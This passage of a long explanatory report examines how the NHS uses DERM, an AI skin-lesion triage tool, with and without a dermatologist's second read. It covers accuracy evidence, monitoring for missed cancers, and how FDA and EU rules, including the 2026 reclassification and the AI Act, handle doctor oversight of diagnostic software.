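A cleared patient receives the result with advice to watch the lesion and seek help if it changes. This closes the urgent cancer referral, but the patient may still have a skin problem. NICE's clinical experts pointed out that DERM recognises only six kinds of benign lesion. If a GP mistakes a painful rash for cancer, a dermatologist might diagnose and treat it at the first appointment, whereas with DERM the patient may just move from the urgent queue to the non-urgent one.

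### How the second read became optional

Birmingham began using DERM in April 2020. A consultant dermatologist working with Skin Analytics, the company that makes DERM, reviewed every case the system had marked for discharge and could send the patient to the hospital's own dermatologists instead. Regulators did not require this review. The company wrote in 2022 that it had introduced the review to reassure hospitals and intended to remove it over the following year. Removing it took longer than planned, and one service moved to autonomous use in December 2024, according to a summary of a conference abstract by Zaman, Fearfield and Thomas.

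NICE's draft guidance recommended only further research. In comments published by NICE, NHS England objected that reviewing photographs still takes up dermatologists' time, so only automated software could really reduce the workload. In May 2025, NICE instead allowed hospitals to use DERM for three years while the company collects more evidence. It asked for regular monitoring, a professional's review for people with black or brown skin, and extra precautions where necessary, which could include a professional's review for everyone. A NICE review in March 2026 updated the evidence plan but left the recommendations unchanged.

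NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* also requires patients to give informed consent before DERM analyses their images. A hospital new to DERM "should consider" a second read at first, and can move to autonomous use once it has local confidence in how staff are using the system. This is a loose test, and Thomas and colleagues, most of whom work for or advise the company, had proposed a stricter one, in which DERM would have to meet its target sensitivity for at least six months at two or more sites before anyone removed the second read.

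NHS England wants the second read to continue for all three years for patients with black or brown skin, because there is so little evidence for them. NICE notes that none of the participants in one of DERM's main studies were black, and only 1% were in another. In Birmingham and West Suffolk, 94 lesions on the two darkest skin types had a final diagnosis. They included one basal cell carcinoma, one case of Bowen's disease and one actinic keratosis. DERM referred all three, but three lesions are too few to establish its sensitivity.

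Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* explains that its platform can automatically send these patients, who typically make up 2% to 4% of all patients, to a clinician when DERM would otherwise discharge them. The platform can do this only if somebody has recorded the patient's skin type. Recording it was optional in the 2021–2022 study, and in Birmingham it was missing for 53% of the lesions analysed.

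DERM has spread quickly. Twenty-five trusts were using it when Bradford adopted it on 30 April 2026, according to Digital Health's *Bradford Teaching Hospitals uses AI to detect skin cancer faster* (2026). NHS Cheshire and Merseyside's *Supporting faster diagnosis in dermatology through AI* reports that five of the six acute trusts in one north-western region had it by then. In October 2026, Skin Analytics (2026) announced that all 18 trusts in NHS England's South East region would start using DERM that autumn, extending it to a further 9 million people. Northern Ireland has also approved autonomous use.

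According to the announcement, DERM correctly rules out skin cancer 99.5% of the time. This appears to be a negative predictive value, and it matches the earlier worked example, in which the software missed one cancer in 20. The company also expects the South East rollout to free the equivalent of 27,000 appointments a year. If each appointment represents one discharged patient, then at an error rate of 0.5%, about 135 people a year would go home with a skin cancer. Dermatologists would miss some of these cancers too, and many of the 135 would probably be slow-growing basal cell carcinomas.

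### Accuracy in the published studies

Two studies compared DERM with dermatologists on the same task. NICE gives these results for detecting skin cancer:

| Study | Assessor | Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DERM-003 | DERM | 96.0% (92.6 to 98.0) | 45.0% |
| DERM-003 | Dermatologist, face to face | 93.8% (90.0 to 96.3) | 77.4% |
| DERM-005 | DERM | 94.0% (84.7 to 98.1) | 73.3% |
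| DERM-005 | Dermatologist, from photographs | 97.0% (88.7 to 99.5) | 71.9% |

NICE's committee found no evidence that DERM is less sensitive than a dermatologist, because the confidence intervals overlap. But overlapping intervals can't establish that the two are equivalent, and neither study tested whether they are. The figures for DERM-005 are consistent with about 67 cancers, of which DERM missed four and the dermatologists missed two. This difference could be due to chance, or DERM could really miss twice as many cancers.

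Specificity affects the workload. In DERM-003, DERM would have kept 55 of every 100 people without cancer on the urgent pathway, while a dermatologist who examined them would have kept 23. DERM did about as well as dermatologists working from photographs. A hospital that already has a good photographic service may therefore gain much less from DERM than one that sees everybody in person.

Thomas and colleagues report on DERM in routine use, with a second read, from July 2021 to October 2022. Version A labelled 871 of 902 skin cancers as cancer. Version B labelled 246 of 248 as cancer and the other two as Bowen's disease, so a dermatologist still saw them. Version A cleared 41% to 49% of the lesions that turned out to be benign, depending on the hospital, and version B cleared 70% to 73%.

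In the company's larger NHS dataset, collected from April 2020 to November 2023, the software had a sensitivity of 97% for skin cancer and 95% for melanoma. The dataset covers 85,955 lesions, but NICE notes that only 27,747 of them had been assessed in hospital services by a recent version and had a usable final outcome. Large totals are common in this literature. EADV's *AI software shows significant improvement in skin cancer detection, new study shows* (2023), a press release from the European dermatology academy, describes a study of 22,356 patients, but the result for the latest software is based on 190 skin cancers, of which it detected 189.

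Skin Analytics also wrote in 2022 that DERM had found 913 of 924 skin cancers in Birmingham, which means it missed 11. Its *Response to British Association of Dermatologists Letter* (2023) reports that a newer version referred all 103 melanomas and all 113 squamous cell carcinomas but only 240 of 247 basal cell carcinomas. Thomas and colleagues describe three rare cases that version A classified as benign. One was a lymphoma with visible changes in the skin. The other two were deposits of melanoma beneath normal-looking skin, and a panel later decided that staff should not have used DERM to assess them.

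The software does worse on lesions that doctors already want to remove. Helen Marsden of Skin Analytics led a study, summarised by HealthDay in April 2026, in which doctors had already chosen every lesion for biopsy, as in PROVE-AI. A product called DERM+ missed eight of 126 melanomas, a sensitivity of 93.7%, and its specificity was 24.4%.

These sensitivities depend on somebody finding the missed cancers. In its 2022 reply, Skin Analytics explained that its figures came from cases where the second reader overturned a discharge and the hospital then made a diagnosis. If the second reader agreed with DERM's decision to discharge a patient with melanoma, the case would not count as a miss unless the patient came back. This is the verification bias described earlier, and removing the second read makes it worse because the company loses its main source of known errors.

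### No cancers among 1,783 discharges

Thomas and colleagues' most impressive result concerns the 1,783 patients whom version B marked for discharge. The second readers sent 734 of them to the hospital's dermatologists, and no skin cancer was found. Thomas and colleagues conclude that there is enough evidence to remove the second read for low-risk lesions.

Zero cancers in a sample does not mean that the true rate is zero. If a share r of such patients had cancer, the chance of finding none among n of them would be (1 − r)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with finding none is the one that makes this chance 5%:

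(1 − r)^1,783 = 0.05, so r ≈ 3 ÷ 1,783 ≈ 0.17%

With 95% confidence, fewer than one in 590 discharged patients had a cancer. But this calculation is valid only if all 1,783 were reliably diagnosed, and 1,049 of them were discharged after a dermatologist had looked at their photographs. The only further evidence about them is that none had come back with a cancer in the same lesion by the end of the study period, when version B had been running for just six months. For the 734 who had another review, the upper limit is 3 ÷ 734, or about 0.41%.

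In DERM's favour, the second readers presumably picked out the most worrying cases, so the patients they discharged should have had fewer cancers than the ones they kept. But some of the 734 may still have been waiting for a biopsy.

In their published critique of the study, Anderson and colleagues found signs that many results were missing. In Birmingham, the share of patients with a recorded skin cancer fell from 15.9% in the months with version A to 8.0% with version B. In West Suffolk, it fell from 15.5% to 9.6%. A change of software can't affect the number of people with cancer whom GPs refer. If the earlier rates had continued, the two trusts would have recorded about 460 more cancers during the second period. Most of these were probably in patients whom DERM had correctly flagged and who were waiting for surgery or a laboratory report, but the paper doesn't show how many were in other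 patients.

The critique also objects that DERM did not assess about a quarter of the 14,500 patients and that the paper doesn't break down the reasons. If staff tended to leave out ambiguous lesions, the remaining ones were easier to classify. Its other objection is that the specificity for benign lesions excludes atypical moles, which are among the hardest to tell from melanoma. In Birmingham, version B classified only 78 of 193 atypical moles as non-malignant. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the study does not support using the software alone.

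Both sides have declared competing interests. The original study's six authors are all employees or clinical advisers of Skin Analytics, which also funded the study and took part in the decision to publish it. One of the three critics has received fees from another company that works on AI for skin cancer.

### What a second read buys

NICE's assessors estimated that if DERM alone has a sensitivity of 95%, adding a professional's review would raise it to about 98%. In the earlier example of 1,000 referrals, 60 of them with cancer, the review would reduce the number of missed cancers from three to about one, assuming all the referrals are eligible for DERM. Thomas and colleagues found that second readers overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's discharges.

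| Per 1,000 eligible referrals | DERM alone | DERM with a second read |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found (of 60) | 57 | 58.8 |
| Cancers missed | 3 | 1.2 |
| Patients discharged at this stage | about 660 | about 330 to 400 |

The second read finds roughly two more cancers and keeps about 260 to 330 more people on the urgent pathway, or around 150 to 180 for each extra cancer.

These inputs come from different studies, so the result is only a rough guide. The number of patients kept is probably too high. In practice, version B of DERM marked 41% of the patients it assessed in Birmingham for discharge, because it also refers precancerous growths and one suspicious lesion is enough to keep a patient. Second readers overturned 163 discharges per 1,000 patients assessed there, and about 125 per 1,000 in West Suffolk.

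The estimate of two cancers per 1,000 patients closely matches the results for version A, where second readers caught 12 cancers among 6,154 patients, or 1.95 per 1,000. At the same rate, they would have caught about nine with version B, but they caught none. If half the cancers were missing from the records, as the critique suggests, the records should still have shown four or five, and the chance of none would be about 1%. So version B was probably better than version A, unless delayed biopsies were especially common among the overturned cases. A second read may therefore find fewer than two extra cancers per 1,000 patients today.

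A doctor's review can also find things other than cancer. Version B classified 123 precancerous or atypical lesions as benign, and a dermatologist might have wanted to treat or monitor some of them.

The dermatologists acting as second readers did not simply approve DERM's results; they rejected nearly half of the all-clears they saw. The breast-screening readers described earlier, by contrast, missed more cancers when the software had marked nothing. The hospital's dermatologists then discharged 270 of the 734 patients whom the reviewers had kept back from version B's list. A reviewer working from photographs has good reason to be cautious, since a missed melanoma could kill someone and an unnecessary referral does the reviewer no harm.

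Skin Analytics estimates that, for a trust with 10,000 referrals, a second read takes about 900 dermatologist appointments and costs £60,000, or 90 appointments and £6,000 per 1,000 referrals. If the second read finds 1.8 more cancers per 1,000 referrals, each extra cancer takes about 50 appointments and £3,300 to find. £3,300 seems modest for finding a cancer earlier. The appointments are harder to spare, and whether this is a good use of them depends on which patients would otherwise have got them.

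### The first results from autonomous use

In autumn 2026, Lucy Thomas of Imperial College London, who led the 2023 paper, presented results from two hospital sites where software like DERM discharged patients without a clinician looking at their images. The software is certified in the highest European risk class. HealthDay (2026) reports that 8,391 patients went through the autonomous pathway and that 86% consented to an autonomous decision.

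The software's discharge rates were 37% and 32% at the two sites. After exclusions, 31% and 25% of patients were discharged on its decision alone. Dermatologists who reviewed the remaining photographs discharged another 24% and 25%. In total, more than half of the patients at one site and half at the other avoided a hospital appointment.

The report describes false negatives as rare and states that no adverse outcomes had been identified "within available follow-up", but it gives neither the number of false negatives nor the length of follow-up. Discharge rates of 25% to 31% imply that between 2,100 and 2,600 people went home without a doctor's review. If 0.5% of them had skin cancer, that would be 10 to 13 people. A slow-growing cancer might not bring a patient back for a year or more, so a short follow-up could easily miss most of these cases.

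Biopsy rates were 26% to 29% with the software, compared with 43% in conventional face-to-face care. This may partly reflect differences between the two groups of patients. NICE notes that GPs still send people with several suspicious lesions or a history of skin cancer directly to a dermatologist, and these people are more likely to need a biopsy. The estimated saving of 2,851 clinician hours, a 62% gain in capacity, is also relative to face-to-face care, so a hospital that already reviews photographs would save less time.

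### Whether the freed time helps other patients

The company's best argument is that when dermatologists recheck moles DERM has judged harmless, other patients wait longer to have their melanomas diagnosed. It told NICE that a third of melanomas and squamous cell carcinomas are found in patients on routine waiting lists, who may wait up to a year, and that these delays disproportionately affect older, Black and Asian people. Hospitals can't quickly hire more dermatologists because specialist training takes at least seven years.

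On the figures above, a second read uses 90 appointments to find 1.8 cancers, a rate of 2%. The same appointments would do more good on the routine list if more than 2% of the patients there have a cancer of similar seriousness. The comparison isn't exact, because a patient on the list will be seen eventually, while a patient with a false all-clear may stop worrying and not return. The argument also works only if hospitals give the appointments to people on the routine list.

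The British Association of Dermatologists, the specialty's professional body, has opposed removing the doctor's review since at least December 2022. In a letter that month, it argued that studies had overestimated the accuracy of software like DERM because they did not cover the more than 2,000 skin diseases seen in practice, and that a consultant would still have to confirm a benign result. It recommended investing in photographic review by dermatologists instead. Skin Analytics replied that DERM does not need to name every disease to separate cancers from harmless lesions, and that no rule requires a consultant to check its output.

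In March 2023 the Association wrote again to complain that it had seen no peer-reviewed evidence from the settings where DERM was in use. It warned hospitals that the law on responsibility for AI decisions was unsettled, and advised them to ask for the company's clinical evaluation report and DERM's exact intended use. The company answered that DERM had passed an independent regulatory assessment and that patients faced greater harm from long waits. The study by Thomas and colleagues, which appeared seven months later, met the Association's demand for peer review but not for independent verification.

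When NICE conditionally approved DERM, the British Association of Dermatologists recommended that every patient have some input from a dermatologist until there was more evidence, according to The Independent's *New AI tool to spot skin cancer to be used in NHS*. The Association has since become more open to the technology. In its *Dermatologists call for AI roadmap to help tackle UK's most common cancer* (2025), Rubeta Matin, who chairs its AI working party, sees "huge promise" in diagnostic AI but warns that better services are not inevitable.

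NICE cites interviews in which patients were very satisfied with how quickly DERM's services assessed them, though some felt that review by a professional was important for them to accept the software. The lay members of NICE's committee preferred a face-to-face examination, and worried that people cleared by software alone might doubt the result and go back to their GP. Those visits would use up some of the time saved.

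There is little independent evidence that waits have become shorter. *Real-world effectiveness of AI-assisted lesion triage on cancer waiting times*, by Carson, Fleming and colleagues, analysed public data from 24 NHS trusts before and after they introduced AI triage and found no consistent reduction in the share of patients who waited more than 28 days for a diagnosis. Some trusts improved and others got worse. Matin co-wrote the study, so this evidence also comes from one side of the dispute, but anyone can check the data.

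The company had reported large improvements. In West Suffolk, for example, the share of urgent patients seen within two weeks rose from about 20% to 95%. The two results are compatible. Under NHS rules, the imaging appointment counted as being seen, so a trust could meet the two-week target by photographing patients promptly. To meet the 28-day target, a trust must tell patients whether they have cancer, and patients DERM flags still need a dermatologist and often a biopsy. A shortage of surgeons or pathologists would delay these patients as much as before.

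### Finding the cancers that DERM misses

Once no doctor reviews the discharges, a hospital needs another way to learn about missed cancers. Linking laboratory reports to DERM's records shows how many flagged lesions were cancers. This is a good way to measure false alarms, but it provides almost no information about missed cancers.

To find missed cancers, someone has to search later pathology reports and cancer records for the names of discharged patients. Thomas and colleagues recommend actively searching for people who return with the same lesion, and note that they may return by a different route. A search within one dermatology service would miss a patient who moved house and had his melanoma removed elsewhere.

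The search can also expose errors by doctors. Four patients in Birmingham came back with cancers, two of them melanomas, in lesions that the service had seen before July 2021. DERM had either referred these lesions for review at the first visit or never assessed them, so the software had not cleared any of them.

Even a trust with good records would be slow to notice a drop in DERM's sensitivity. A trust might receive 10,000 urgent referrals a year, with 7,500 patients eligible for DERM, 450 of whom have cancer. At a sensitivity of 95%, DERM finds about 428 cancers and misses 22. If a fault lowers its sensitivity to 90%, it finds 405 and misses 45. The number of missed cancers has roughly doubled, but the trust sees only that it diagnosed 23 fewer cancers than the year before, and chance alone often changes the total by 20.

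A change in the share of patients discharged gives a faster warning. If a new phone makes every image slightly paler and DERM starts clearing half of its patients instead of a third, staff can notice within days, though they still have to find out whether the extra discharges were wrong. Equipment checks also help. A routine audit at the two trusts found that staff had taken a few pictures with a type of dermoscope that the company had not approved for DERM.

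A hospital could also keep the second read for a random tenth of its discharges. In the example, reviewers would then find one or two missed cancers a year at the normal sensitivity, and two or three after the fault. A single trust could not tell that increase from chance variation. Twenty-five trusts of that size would together find about 34 in a normal year and 68 in a year after the fault, an unmistakable difference. Monitoring therefore works much better if hospitals pool their results.

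The manufacturer, Skin Analytics, currently does most of the monitoring of DERM. UK regulations require it to monitor the software and report certain incidents, but they don't specify which data to collect or how often. For each known miss, the company convenes three dermatologists and an AI expert, who review the images and the laboratory report and decide whether the lesion should have been excluded, looked unusual or exposed a weakness in the software. It shares performance reports with hospitals every quarter. Thomas and colleagues also propose a register of errors, with locally agreed thresholds for triggering an investigation.

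Hospitals have to supply the biopsy results. According to NICE, an assessment with an NHS dermatologist's review costs £38.20, and the price falls to £35.90 if the hospital shares those results with Skin Analytics. NHS England expects trusts to collect data with the company under NICE's evidence plan, and promised an independent group to oversee the collection. However, the company's guidance for hospitals says that the evidence requirement applies only to the company and that individual sites may decline to take part. If the sites with the weakest record-keeping stay out, the pooled results will look better than they should.

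If results are bad, the company can withdraw a version, the regulator can intervene, and NICE can revise or withdraw its guidance. A hospital can act faster than any of them by restoring the second read while somebody investigates. For this it needs a named person who looks at the figures and has the authority to restore the second read.

Southampton Clinical Trials Unit's *REAL-DERM* describes a forthcoming comparison of up to 16 NHS trusts, about half of them using DERM, with records from at least 200,000 adults. NHS England commissioned it, and university and NHS researchers will analyse the results without the company's involvement. The study will compare autonomous use of DERM with DERM-supported triage, photographic review by dermatologists and direct referral. If 6% of the 100,000 or more patients in services with DERM have cancer, there will be about 6,000 cancers, enough to detect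 even small differences in sensitivity, provided the records are complete.

REAL-DERM was still being set up in 2026, and NICE's three-year evidence period ends in May 2028. The government expects AI triage to be standard practice in dermatology by 2028 to 2029 if NICE approves, according to its 10-year health plan as quoted by Skin Analytics. The South East rollout leaves fewer trusts without DERM for comparison. REAL-DERM relies on routine records, and the records of people discharged shortly before the researchers collect the data will provide very little evidence of how many cancers DERM misses.

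## Rules that reserve the diagnosis for a doctor

English hospitals can let DERM discharge patients because its manufacturer obtained certification for that use. Most diagnostic software is authorised for narrower uses. The main legal limit on it is its intended use, which is the manufacturer's authorised statement of who may use the device, on which patients and for what decision. In the United States, the FDA reviews this statement together with the evidence for the device, and a company that promotes the software for something else breaks the law.

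### Two intended-use statements

According to Paige Prostate's statement, which Innolitics reproduces, the output "should not be used as the primary diagnosis", and pathologists should use the software only together with their complete standard evaluation of the slide. A pathologist would violate the first instruction by reporting cancer only because the software had flagged the slide, and would violate the second by looking only at the marked spot, even if her diagnosis was right.

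The rest of the statement limits the software to needle biopsies of the prostate, one Philips scanner and one viewing program, so using it with another company's scanner is outside the intended use. The FDA also wrote the main limits into its regulation for this type of software. Later such products must carry a statement that they are adjuncts, and their labelling must describe situations in which they may fail, such as poor image quality.

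The FDA concluded that Paige Prostate's benefits outweigh its risks, provided pathologists follow the labelling. Pathologists are supposed to make their own diagnosis before displaying the software's result, but the software analyses each slide as soon as the laboratory has scanned it, so the result is ready before they open the case.

For skin lesions, the FDA has one class of device for doctors trained in diagnosing skin cancer and another for doctors without that training. The first product in the second class was DermaSensor, which the FDA authorised in January 2024. It displays "Monitor" or "Investigate Further", the latter with a score from 1 to 10. DermaSensor uses spectroscopy and does not analyse images. A probe shines white light into the lesion and collects the light that scatters back, and a classifier analyses how the intensity of that light varies with wavelength. DermaSensor's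 results are therefore weak evidence of how accurately software can read photographs. But the class covers software that analyses "optical or other physical properties" of a lesion, which is probably broad enough to include image classifiers.

According to the FDA's decision summary on Innolitics, DermaSensor is for patients aged 40 and over with a lesion that a doctor already finds suspicious. It helps doctors who are not dermatologists decide whether to refer the patient. The FDA calls this a second read, but the doctor assesses the lesion before the device does, which is the reverse of the NHS arrangement. The device is not a standalone diagnostic, and doctors should not use it to confirm a diagnosis of skin cancer. A GP should therefore refer a patient without using it if convinced that a mole is a melanoma, and should not use it on a mole that does not look suspicious.

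The main study of DermaSensor shows why these limits matter. The device flagged 214 of 224 cancers and severely atypical moles, a sensitivity of 95.5%, but labelled only 281 of 1,355 other lesions "Monitor", a specificity of 20.7%. Ten of the 291 lesions labelled "Monitor", or about one in 29, were therefore high-risk, and a GP who sent home everyone with that result would have missed all ten. Screening would produce many false alarms. At the same specificity, a patient with 50 harmless marks would get about 40 results of "Investigate Further".

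An intended-use statement can also change how accurate a device looks. DermaSensor detected 42 of 48 melanomas and severely atypical moles (87.5%) in patients of all ages, and 37 of 41 (90.2%) in the intended age group. The age limit excluded younger patients, in whom it had detected five of seven, but seven cases are too few to measure its accuracy in that group.

Three reader studies tested what primary care doctors did with the result:

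| Lesions in the study | Doctors | Sensitivity without / with device | Specificity without / with device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected skin cancers of all three common types | 108 | 82.0% / 91.4% | 44.2% / 32.4% |
| Mainly pigmented lesions | 77 | 80.5% / 86.3% | 45.7% / 35.1% |
| Lesions suggestive of melanoma | 118 | 73.7% / 81.8% | 44.2% / 38.6% |

In the first study, doctors saw the device's result together with the picture, unlike in a second read. In the other two, they made a decision before seeing the result and could then change it. In all three, they found more cancers and referred more harmless lesions. After seeing the result, doctors in the study of pigmented lesions corrected 248 decisions not to refer a patient but abandoned 49 correct referrals.

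Under the labelling, doctors should decide whether to refer a suspicious pigmented lesion mainly on their own concern if the patient has skin type IV, V or VI, for which the FDA had few data. In the pigmented-lesion study, doctors' sensitivity for melanoma in type IV skin fell from 72.7% without the device to 57.8% with it. This drop justifies caution, but it is based on only two melanomas and does not establish that the device makes doctors worse at detecting melanoma.

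### MelaFind and the result doctors were told not to rely on

MelaFind, an earlier device for dermatologists, used a handheld camera to take ten pictures of a pigmented lesion at wavelengths from blue to near infrared. From these images, its software classified the lesion as positive or negative. The FDA at first found the device "not approvable". In November 2010 the FDA's outside advisers voted eight to seven, with one abstention, that the benefits outweighed the risks, according to The Gray Sheet's *FDA Panel Narrowly Endorses Mela Sciences’ Melanoma Detection System* (2010). The FDA approved the device a year later. The company's chief executive, Joseph Gulfo, credited the reversal partly to a binding agreement with the FDA on the study protocol.

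The study behind the approval enrolled 1,831 lesions, nearly all of which dermatologists already wanted to biopsy. As the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2011) reports, MelaFind detected 112 of 114 melanomas that the dermatologists had not already diagnosed as definite. Its specificity was 10.6%, compared with about 5% for the dermatologists. Two simple ratios show how much a doctor could learn from each result:

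effect of a positive result on the odds of melanoma = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity) = 0.983 ÷ 0.894 ≈ 1.1

effect of a negative result on the odds of melanoma = (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity = 0.017 ÷ 0.106 ≈ 0.16

A positive result raised the odds of melanoma by only about 10%, because MelaFind flagged almost every lesion. A negative result was far more informative, cutting the odds to about a sixth. But the advisers worried that a dermatologist might leave a suspicious lesion in place because of a negative result. The FDA addressed this in the label, instructing doctors to consider a biopsy after a positive result and to base the decision after a negative one on the rest of the clinical assessment.

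In a separate online study, MelaFind had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 9%, while 110 dermatologists averaged 72% sensitivity and 51% specificity. Four of the dermatologists averaged 97% sensitivity, with a specificity of 10%. A dermatologist could therefore match MelaFind by deciding to biopsy nearly every lesion.

The advisers were also concerned about lesions that MelaFind could not read, which made up about 9% of the total. Of these unreadable lesions, 18.7% were melanomas or other high-grade lesions. The label therefore included an instruction for doctors to reconsider such lesions carefully for biopsy. The FDA also restricted the device to trained dermatologists, because the advisers feared that others would choose the wrong lesions.

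The FDA required a study of MelaFind in routine use as a condition of approval. The study was to record how many of the lesions doctors examined met the labelled indications, how often doctors biopsied lesions with each result, and what happened over two years to patients who had no biopsy. This would have shown whether doctors followed the label. But the company changed the device's software and firmware, and the study ended in 2016, according to a briefing for FDA advisers (FDA, 2022). The FDA instead accepted a reader study of the modified version, in which the sensitivity of 160 dermatologists rose from 76% to 92% and their specificity from 52% to 79%, according to Practical Dermatology.

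MelaFind had only 90 owners in the US, according to the 2017 annual report (*Form 10-K*) of its maker, STRATA Skin Sciences. The company told them in March 2017 that it would stop supporting the device that September, because too few dermatologists had accepted it to justify further investment. The limited value of a positive result may partly explain the low acceptance, though the report does not give this reason.

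### The 2026 order

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by the controls they need. Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, only have to meet general rules on registration and manufacturing. Class II devices also have to meet special controls, which are requirements for a particular type of device. Class III devices, such as breast implants, have risks the FDA cannot yet manage this way, and each one needs its own premarket approval. A new type of device starts in class III unless the FDA decides otherwise.

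MelaFind and Nevisense were both in class III. Nevisense passes a weak electric current through a lesion and measures the resistance. The FDA approved it in 2017, after a study in which it had a sensitivity of 96.6% and a specificity of 34.4%. On 25 March 2026 the FDA moved both types of device to class II in an order published in the Federal Register as *General and Plastic Surgery Devices; Reclassification of Optical Diagnostic Devices*, which took effect on 24 April. The order covers adjunctive skin devices for physicians trained in diagnosing and managing skin cancer. It does not affect DermaSensor, which was already in class II.

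A manufacturer of such a device can now apply through a shorter procedure, the 510(k). It must show that its product is substantially equivalent to an already authorised device, called a predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer no longer has to submit a full description of its factory or the annual reports that class III requires.

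This could open the market to ordinary dermoscopic classifiers. The FDA acknowledges that dermoscopic images may serve as input, although its two existing examples use multispectral images and electrical measurements. A company would still have to argue that its neural network raises no new kind of safety question compared with either the electrical probe or the multispectral camera, which its maker stopped supporting in 2017.

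#### The advisers' doubts

In June 2022 the FDA proposed moving the devices to class II, and a month later it put the proposal to its advisory panel. Most members thought there was not enough information to write adequate special controls. They wanted to know more about how the devices performed in everyday use, including in different groups of patients, and several wanted studies after approval. Some opposed the move altogether. Panel members also worried that accuracy might drift over time.

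The FDA went ahead nearly four years later. It argued that MelaFind's application, published studies and the agency's own databases of recalls and adverse events provided enough evidence. It also argued that the law allows it to write special controls from data on a single device. It responded to the concern about drift by saying that both existing devices have fixed algorithms. Software that keeps learning during use would probably fall outside the class. A manufacturer that retrains its software or changes the threshold would usually need a new 510(k), unless the FDA had already approved a plan for that change.

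The adverse-event record is the weakest part of this reply. MelaFind had only 90 owners in the United States, so few reports would have reached the FDA even if the device had misled some of them.

The FDA's other main argument was that the risk is lower because doctors use these devices only in addition to their own assessment. Yet the order lists "overreliance on the device output" as a form of misuse that may lower accuracy. In experiments with liver and larynx slides, wrong advice led pathologists to give up correct diagnoses, which suggests that this misuse is common even among specialists. The strength of the FDA's argument therefore depends on how well the controls prevent overreliance.

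#### The special controls

| Subject | What the manufacturer has to do |
|---|---|
| Doctors using the device | Show that they characterise lesions more accurately than doctors without it |
| The device alone | Show at least 90% sensitivity for lesions likely to spread, or justify a lower figure; justify the specificity |
| Test cases | Include a representative range of ages, body sites and skin types, with lesions chosen by typical users such as dermatologists |
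| Equipment | Test the software with specified cameras or sensors, different operators and difficult conditions |
| Usability | Show that the intended users can use the device safely |
| Labelling | Give results for relevant groups of patients, describe the training population and state known limits |
| Routine use | Collect data after clearance, unless the FDA decides that the earlier evidence is enough |

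The label must also state that the device is not a standalone diagnostic, is not for confirming a clinical diagnosis and is for physicians trained in skin cancer.

The 90% sensitivity requirement addresses the panel's fear of missed melanomas. But there is no minimum specificity, so a device like MelaFind, which flags nine out of ten harmless lesions, could still qualify if its maker gave a convincing clinical reason.

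The requirement that doctors do better with the device is potentially the most valuable, because it tests doctor and device together, as patients will encounter them. But the FDA does not prescribe how to measure accuracy, so a company could call the same doctors better or slightly worse with the device, depending on the measure it chose. In DermaSensor's first reader study, doctors' sensitivity rose by 9.4 percentage points with the device and their specificity fell by 11.8, so the average of the two fell slightly, but the area under the curve rose from 0.708 to 0.762.

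The FDA generally expects a manufacturer to submit a plan for studying the device in routine use within 30 days of clearance, and to agree it with the agency within 90. Enrolment should reach 20% one year after the plan is approved, 50% after two years and 100% after three. The final report is due three months after the last patient's last follow-up. Even with no follow-up period, the report would be due about three and a half years after clearance, and doctors can use the device on patients in the meantime.

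#### What remains outside the class

Several commenters wanted the class to cover use by general practitioners. The FDA refused because it considers training in skin cancer important for choosing suitable lesions and using the result safely. It also excluded general screening and triage, for which it would need more data. A US manufacturer could not use this class to sell software that, like DERM in England, discharges patients without a doctor. The class also excludes apps for the public. When the FDA published the order, it had not authorised any app that gives lay users diagnostic information about skin lesions.

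### Why a doctor's review does not exempt image software

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the US Congress exempted some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device. The exemption is partly for programs whose reasoning a health professional can check independently. It does not cover software that analyses medical images, even if a dermatologist or other doctor reviews the output.

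For example, a program that added up the points a GP had entered for the 7-point checklist, showed the sum and recommended an urgent referral could qualify for the exemption, but one that made the same recommendation from a photograph of the mole would be a device. The distinction makes sense because a GP can check the addition but not how millions of weights turned the pixels into a score. She can only form her own opinion of the mole and compare it with the result.

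Whether software is a medical device also depends on its maker's intended use. A general-purpose chatbot that its maker does not offer for diagnosis may fall outside the definition, even if a doctor uploads a photograph of a mole to it. The doctor then gets advice from software that has no authorised intended use, without the test results and warnings that a device's label would provide.

### Human oversight in European law

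The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets oversight rules that apply alongside its medical device law. Diagnostic software usually counts as high-risk under the Act if an independent body has to assess it as a medical device. Article 14 requires the provider, normally the manufacturer, to design such software so that people can oversee it. The person overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. That person must also be able to disregard or reverse a result, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias.

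Article 26 requires the deployer, which would be the hospital or practice, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in the task. A hospital could not meet this duty by naming a junior doctor who is not allowed to overrule the software, or a consultant who has no time to look at its results.

Neither article requires a doctor to approve every diagnosis. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. It has no similar rule for medicine. A hospital could therefore argue that a dermatologist who monitors discharge rates, investigates errors and can switch the software off provides adequate oversight, even if she never sees most of the images.

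The duty concerning automation bias is hard to meet through design. A manufacturer can warn doctors about the bias, but even the 20-hour course in the randomised trial described earlier did not fully protect physicians from wrong advice. The Act requires the means of oversight but does not set a minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The 2026 Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, including medical devices. Separately, the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to revise the device regulations and move medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most high-risk duties do not apply directly.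 If that proposal became law unchanged, hospitals would have to look mainly to device law for rules on oversight.

EU device law already allows autonomous use. Software that supports diagnosis is generally in class IIa or higher, and in class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. For class III, an independent body examines the manufacturer's clinical evidence against the stated purpose of the device. If that purpose includes discharging patients without a doctor's review, and the body accepts the evidence, the certificate covers this use. Great Britain still accepts EU certificates, so software certified for this use can operate in English hospitals.

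A hospital cannot tell from a device's risk class alone whether it may leave out the doctor. MelaFind was in class III in the United States and was strictly an aid to the doctor. A hospital has to read the device's intended purpose, as the British Association of Dermatologists advised trusts to do with DERM.

### Duties of doctors and laboratories

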